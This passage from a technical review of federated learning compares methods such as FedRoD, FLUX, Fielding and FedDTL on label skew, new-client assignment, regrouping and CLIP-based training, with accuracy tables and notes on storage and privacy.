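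Ditto trains a separate personal model and uses a penalty to keep it close to the shared one, while FedDyn adds a penalty that reduces drift during local training. FedRoD's main advantage is in general accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1, it beats FedAvg by 10.9 points on the general test but by only 2.0 on the personal test, where FedDyn almost matches FedRoD.

The balanced loss accounts for nearly all the gain in general accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.3, FedAvg with this loss and a single head reached 76.8% general accuracy, almost the same as FedRoD. But the personal accuracy of its client models fell from 85.1% to 76.1%, because the loss had removed a bias that helps on skewed data. Fine-tuning the shared model on each client's data raised personal accuracy back to 84.5%, about two points below what FedRoD achieves with its second head. A client in a clustered method such as FedRC could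 fine-tune a copy of its group's model in the same way.

The choice of balanced loss also matters. Giving rare classes more weight lowered general accuracy from 68.6% with ordinary cross-entropy to 65.8%. This fits Menon and colleagues' argument that weights have little effect on networks that can fit every training example, but that argument does not explain why accuracy fell.

FedRoD's general model still loses accuracy as client data become more skewed, dropping 8.4 points on CIFAR-10 when α falls from 0.3 to 0.1. The general head still has to learn each client's missing classes from the other clients. On handwritten digits from 2,185 writers, where clients differ mainly in handwriting, FedRoD scored only 0.3 points above FedAvg on both tests.

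#### Personal heads for new clients

A new client has no personal head. A second version of FedRoD can give it one without any training on the new client, using a small network that clients train together. This network takes the share of each class in a client's data as input and outputs the weights of that client's head.

To test this, Chen and Chao trained on 50 clients and then measured own-distribution accuracy on 50 others at α = 0.3:

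| Method | CIFAR-10, before / after fine-tuning | CIFAR-100, before / after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 56.2% / 76.0% | 38.9% / 54.3% |
| FedRoD, general head only at first | 62.4% / 80.2% | 40.0% / 58.2% |
| FedRoD, head from class shares | 75.7% / 81.5% | 40.7% / 59.0% |

Knowing the class shares adds 13 points on CIFAR-10 before any fine-tuning, but less than one on CIFAR-100. If the general head's probabilities were accurate, adding log πᵢ(y) to its logits would make the same correction without an extra network.

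### Choosing between the heads

A client with both a general and a local head has to choose which one to use. A radiology department may know whether a batch of scans comes from its usual patients or from a new emergency unit, and can choose on that basis. Without such information, the client has to choose based on the inputs.

FedTHE, from *Test-Time Robust Personalization for Federated Learning* (2022), mixes the outputs of a general and a personal head:

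mixed output = e · general output + (1 − e) · personal output

The method sets the weight e separately for each input and needs no labels at test time. It is meant for clients whose data change after training.

One input gives only weak evidence about the distribution it came from. In the Gaussian example, when x is between 0 and 1.47, the 95/5 client's general head predicts B and its personal head predicts A. If the client always uses the prediction of the more certain head, it switches from A to B at 0.74, halfway between the two thresholds. This gives 94% accuracy on its own distribution and 78% on balanced data. On each distribution, the rule does better than one head but worse than the other.

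FedTHE makes a similar compromise, scoring below FedAvg's plain shared model on other clients' data. Those data are not a balanced test set, but the result shows that mixing can lose some of the general model's accuracy.

A batch of inputs contains more information than a single input. The client can use Lipton and colleagues' method to estimate the batch's class shares q(y), then add log q(y) to the general model's logits. In the Gaussian example, this would give close to 96% accuracy on a 95/5 batch and 84% on a balanced one. However, the client would need error rates from other clients for the classes missing from its own data.

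### Assigning a new client to a group

Clustered methods offer a client several models instead of two. To choose among them, IFCA needs labelled data, which a newly opened hospital lacks. *FLUX* (Fenoglio, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) uses unlabelled data to choose a group model.

FLUX begins with ordinary FedAvg. Once the shared model's accuracy stops rising quickly, each client runs its data through the model's feature extractor and compresses the features to ten numbers per input. The client sends the server the mean and spread of these numbers, both across all its data and for each class. The server groups clients with similar statistics, without knowing the number of groups in advance, and trains one model per group.

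A new client without labels can compute only the overall mean and spread. FLUX compares these with the average description of each group and gives the client the nearest group's model. The comparison reflects class shares because the overall mean of the features is

h̄ = Σ π(c) · h̄(c)

where h̄(c) is the mean for class c. A client with many cats has a mean close to the mean for cats.

#### When the nearest group helps

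Suppose the server has two group models from the Gaussian example, one for a 95/5 prior and one for 5/95. With x itself as the feature, the groups' means are −0.9 and +0.9. A new client with a 90/10 prior has a mean of −0.8, which is closer to the first group's mean, so the server gives it the first model. That model scores 93% on the client's own data, compared with 84% for a shared model with a threshold of 0.

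A new client with balanced data has a mean of 0, equally far from both groups. Choosing between the group models cannot help this client, because either one gives it 66% accuracy, while the shared model gives 84%. In this example, the first group's model beats the shared one only if class A makes up more than about 77% of the new client's data.

The same applies to the earlier example of five groups with two classes each, where no group model can exceed 20% accuracy on balanced data. The client's description could at least reveal that no group fits. In the Gaussian example, a balanced client's data have a variance of 2, compared with 1.19 for either group. A server could use a general model when no group is close, but FLUX always assigns the client to the nearest group.

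#### What FLUX's experiments test

Fenoglio and colleagues assume that every client's data come from one of the distributions that the groups represent. Each test client in their experiments therefore has a correct group, which is known in one condition and which the method has to infer in the other. If all the groups were skewed, a client with balanced data would not belong to any of them.

Their label-skew tests used ten clients and eight levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, clients had all ten classes, and at the hardest, each had one of five sets of three classes. These are the average accuracies over all levels:

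| Dataset | FedAvg | FedDrift, group known | FedDrift, group unknown | FLUX, group known | FLUX, group unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.9% | 96.4% | 71.8% | 96.8% | 96.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 72.8% | 86.0% | 61.4% | 85.9% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 37.4% | 49.0% | 35.4% | 50.4% | 46.2% |

FLUX loses at most about four points when it has to infer the group, so the assignment works well for clients that resemble a group. FedDrift groups clients by their losses, so it cannot assign an unlabelled client. Methods with this limitation were tested by averaging the predictions of all the group models, weighted by group size. That average scored below FedAvg on all three datasets, by 20 points on MNIST. This fits the earlier example, in which skewed models outweighed the only one that can recognise cats.

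The scores measure accuracy on the classes each client has. At the hardest level, a group model that recognises only its own three classes could reach at most 30% on balanced data. Training was also short, with ten rounds of two local passes each, so FedAvg's 37.4% on CIFAR-10 probably understates what a general model could achieve.

Unlabelled data cannot reveal concept shift, because two groups with the same images but different labels have identical overall descriptions. Fenoglio and colleagues acknowledge this and leave concept shift out of the tests with unknown groups.

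### Regrouping clients when their data change

An existing client's data can also change so that it no longer fits its group. *Fielding* (Li, Avdiukhin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tracks clients' class shares and updates the groups during training. When a client's shares change, the server moves it to the nearest group. If two clients in the same group then differ by more than a set threshold, the server regroups all clients with k-means. Each new group model starts as the average of its members' previous group models.

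The threshold adjusts automatically because regrouping all clients after every small change made accuracy unstable. It doubles when two changes in a row trigger a full regrouping, and otherwise slowly falls.

Li and colleagues compared Fielding with groups that stayed fixed after the first round. The first column of figures gives the average change in a client's class shares each time new data arrived, on a scale where 2 means that no class stayed the same:

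| Dataset | Change in class shares | Fixed groups | Fielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 0.14 | 76.3% | 78.8% |
| Waymo Open (driving videos) | 0.14 | 86.6% | 89.4% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 0.30 | 48.4% | 52.4% |
| Open Images | 1.18 | 19.9% | 44.0% |

The gain is by far the largest on Open Images, where the changes in client data were artificial and extreme. Each client received a new set of classes every 50 rounds and kept only the data from the latest 100 rounds, so its classes changed completely over time. In the other three datasets, the changes came from the recordings themselves. On Cityscapes and Waymo Open, fixed groups did no better than a single shared model, so letting the groups become outdated removed the whole benefit of clustering.

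These scores are averages over the clients' own current data, so they do not measure balanced accuracy. If a lung hospital starts to treat fractures, a general model would be useful from the first fracture patient. The hospital could also move to a group with more fractures, but only after it had labelled enough of them to change its class shares, and that group's model would be skewed too.

### Starting from a pretrained model

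With a pretrained model such as CLIP, each client has a general model before federated training begins. CLIP turns the image and each class name into vectors, then predicts the class whose vector best matches the image's. Each name's vector serves as that class's weights in the classifier, so even a class missing from every client's data can have useful weights.

*Decoupled Training with Local Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in Federated Learning* measures how much of this general ability survives training. It scores models on three sets of classes: "local" classes, which the client has, "base" classes, which cover all clients, and "novel" classes, which no client has. The experiments had five clients and nine image datasets. In the most skewed setting, no two clients had a class in common. These are the average scores when clients trained on all their data:

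| Method | Local | Base | Novel | Base, IID data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without training | 80.2% | 79.6% | 82.0% | 79.8% |
| pFedDC | 97.4% | 28.8% | 40.2% | 91.5% |
| pFedMMA | 98.3% | 31.5% | 45.3% | 92.8% |
| FedMaPLe | 79.8% | 80.6% | 69.4% | 94.0% |
| FedDTL | 91.5% | 91.6% | 77.7% | 94.1% |

On base classes, the two personalised methods, pFedDC and pFedMMA, end about 50 points below the CLIP model they started from. This is close to the average of around 20% that a model would score if it recognised only its own client's classes, so local training had destroyed most of CLIP's ability to recognise the others. Base accuracy is not exactly balanced accuracy, because some of the nine datasets have classes of unequal size, but the gap is too large for this to matter much.

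Training on more data made pFedMMA less accurate on base classes. It scored 56.6% with only 16 training images per class, 25 points more than with the full data. The additional images came only from classes the client already had, and they added training steps in which the model could lose accuracy on the other classes.

The personalised methods score higher on local classes only when clients' classes do not overlap. At α = 0.1 with full data, pFedMMA scored 84.1% on local classes and 62.6% on base classes, while FedDTL scored 92.7% and 92.4%.

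#### How FedDTL protects the other classes

In FedDTL, the paper's own method, clients train the part of CLIP that processes images, and the server trains the part that processes class names, using image features that the clients upload. The class-name features stay fixed during local training, so a client cannot directly lower the weights of classes missing from its data. The server trains the classifier on features from all the clients, much as CCVR does with synthetic features.

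After some rounds of ordinary training, clients switch to reinforcement learning. The model makes several predictions for each image, using slightly altered versions of its features. Training favours the correct predictions, while a penalty limits how far the model moves from an earlier version.

Tests on seven of the datasets separate the effects. The baseline, FedLoRA, starts from the same CLIP model and averages clients' updates in the usual way:

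| Method, full data | Base, IID | Base, no shared classes | Novel, no shared classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedLoRA | 91.8% | 58.1% | 70.5% |
| With server-trained class names | 91.4% | 86.7% | 73.6% |
| With reinforcement learning | 91.7% | 47.9% | 76.4% |
| FedDTL (both) | 92.8% | 90.6% | 80.6% |

A pretrained start is not enough by itself against label skew, which costs FedLoRA 34 points, although it helped against feature shift in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. Training the class names at the server recovers most of the lost points. Reinforcement learning protects performance on novel classes, but without the server's training it lowers base accuracy by ten points.

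A further test suggests that label skew harms the personalised methods more than differences in image style do. When each client had one DomainNet style and all ten classes, pFedDC averaged 87.1% over the styles. When the experimenters split each style among three clients with α = 0.1, its average fell to 59.9%, while FedDTL stayed at about 93%. The clients' smaller datasets may also have contributed to the drop. *Generalized and Personalized Federated Learning with Black-Box Foundation Models via Orthogonal Transformations* (2025) also reports both general and personal accuracy, but its five datasets mainly test differences in style, location and handwriting.

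#### One model or two

FedDTL's local and base scores are almost equal, so it gives clients a good general model without a separate local one. When clients have no classes in common, not having a local model leaves FedDTL about seven points below pFedMMA on local classes.

A client may be able to recover some local accuracy without more training. CLIP with no additional training scores about the same on local and base classes, which suggests that models had to choose among all the base classes in both tests. A client that knows it will see only its own classes can rule out the others when it predicts. It can drop that restriction as soon as its patients or customers change, whereas a model that has forgotten the other classes must relearn them.

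### Storage, computation and privacy

A client that wants both of FedRoD's scores needs to store two extractors as well as two heads, because the general score comes from the server's averaged network and the personal score comes from the client's locally trained copy. The second head takes little space. With 512 features and 100 classes, it has 51,200 weights, while image networks often have millions.

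Keeping two versions of a model takes less extra storage when both build on the same large pretrained model. FedDTL uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of them. For a 768 by 768 weight matrix, a rank-4 addition has 6,144 numbers, about 1% of the original. A client could store the large model once, with one addition for general use and another for its own data.

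The computation and communication needed for training vary more. FedRoD trains both heads in the same passes over the data. FLUX's descriptions add at most 0.35% to what a client sends, while IFCA sends every group model to every participating client. Fielding groups clients by label counts because these are quick to collect. On FMoW, grouping by gradients would have taken the average client 117 seconds for communication and 50 for computation.

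Label counts also reveal the most about a client, and Li and colleagues recommend them mainly where clients trust the server. FLUX can add random noise to its descriptions, with a smaller privacy budget ε meaning stricter privacy. At ε = 1, accuracy for clients with unknown groups fell only slightly, from 94.4% to 93.8%, but at ε = 0.1 it fell to 74.5%.

FedDTL's clients upload features of individual images. Adding noise to these features lowered base accuracy only from 91.6% to 91.4% when clients had no classes in common and trained on all their data. Sending a few averaged features per class instead of features for each image lowered it to 81.9%.
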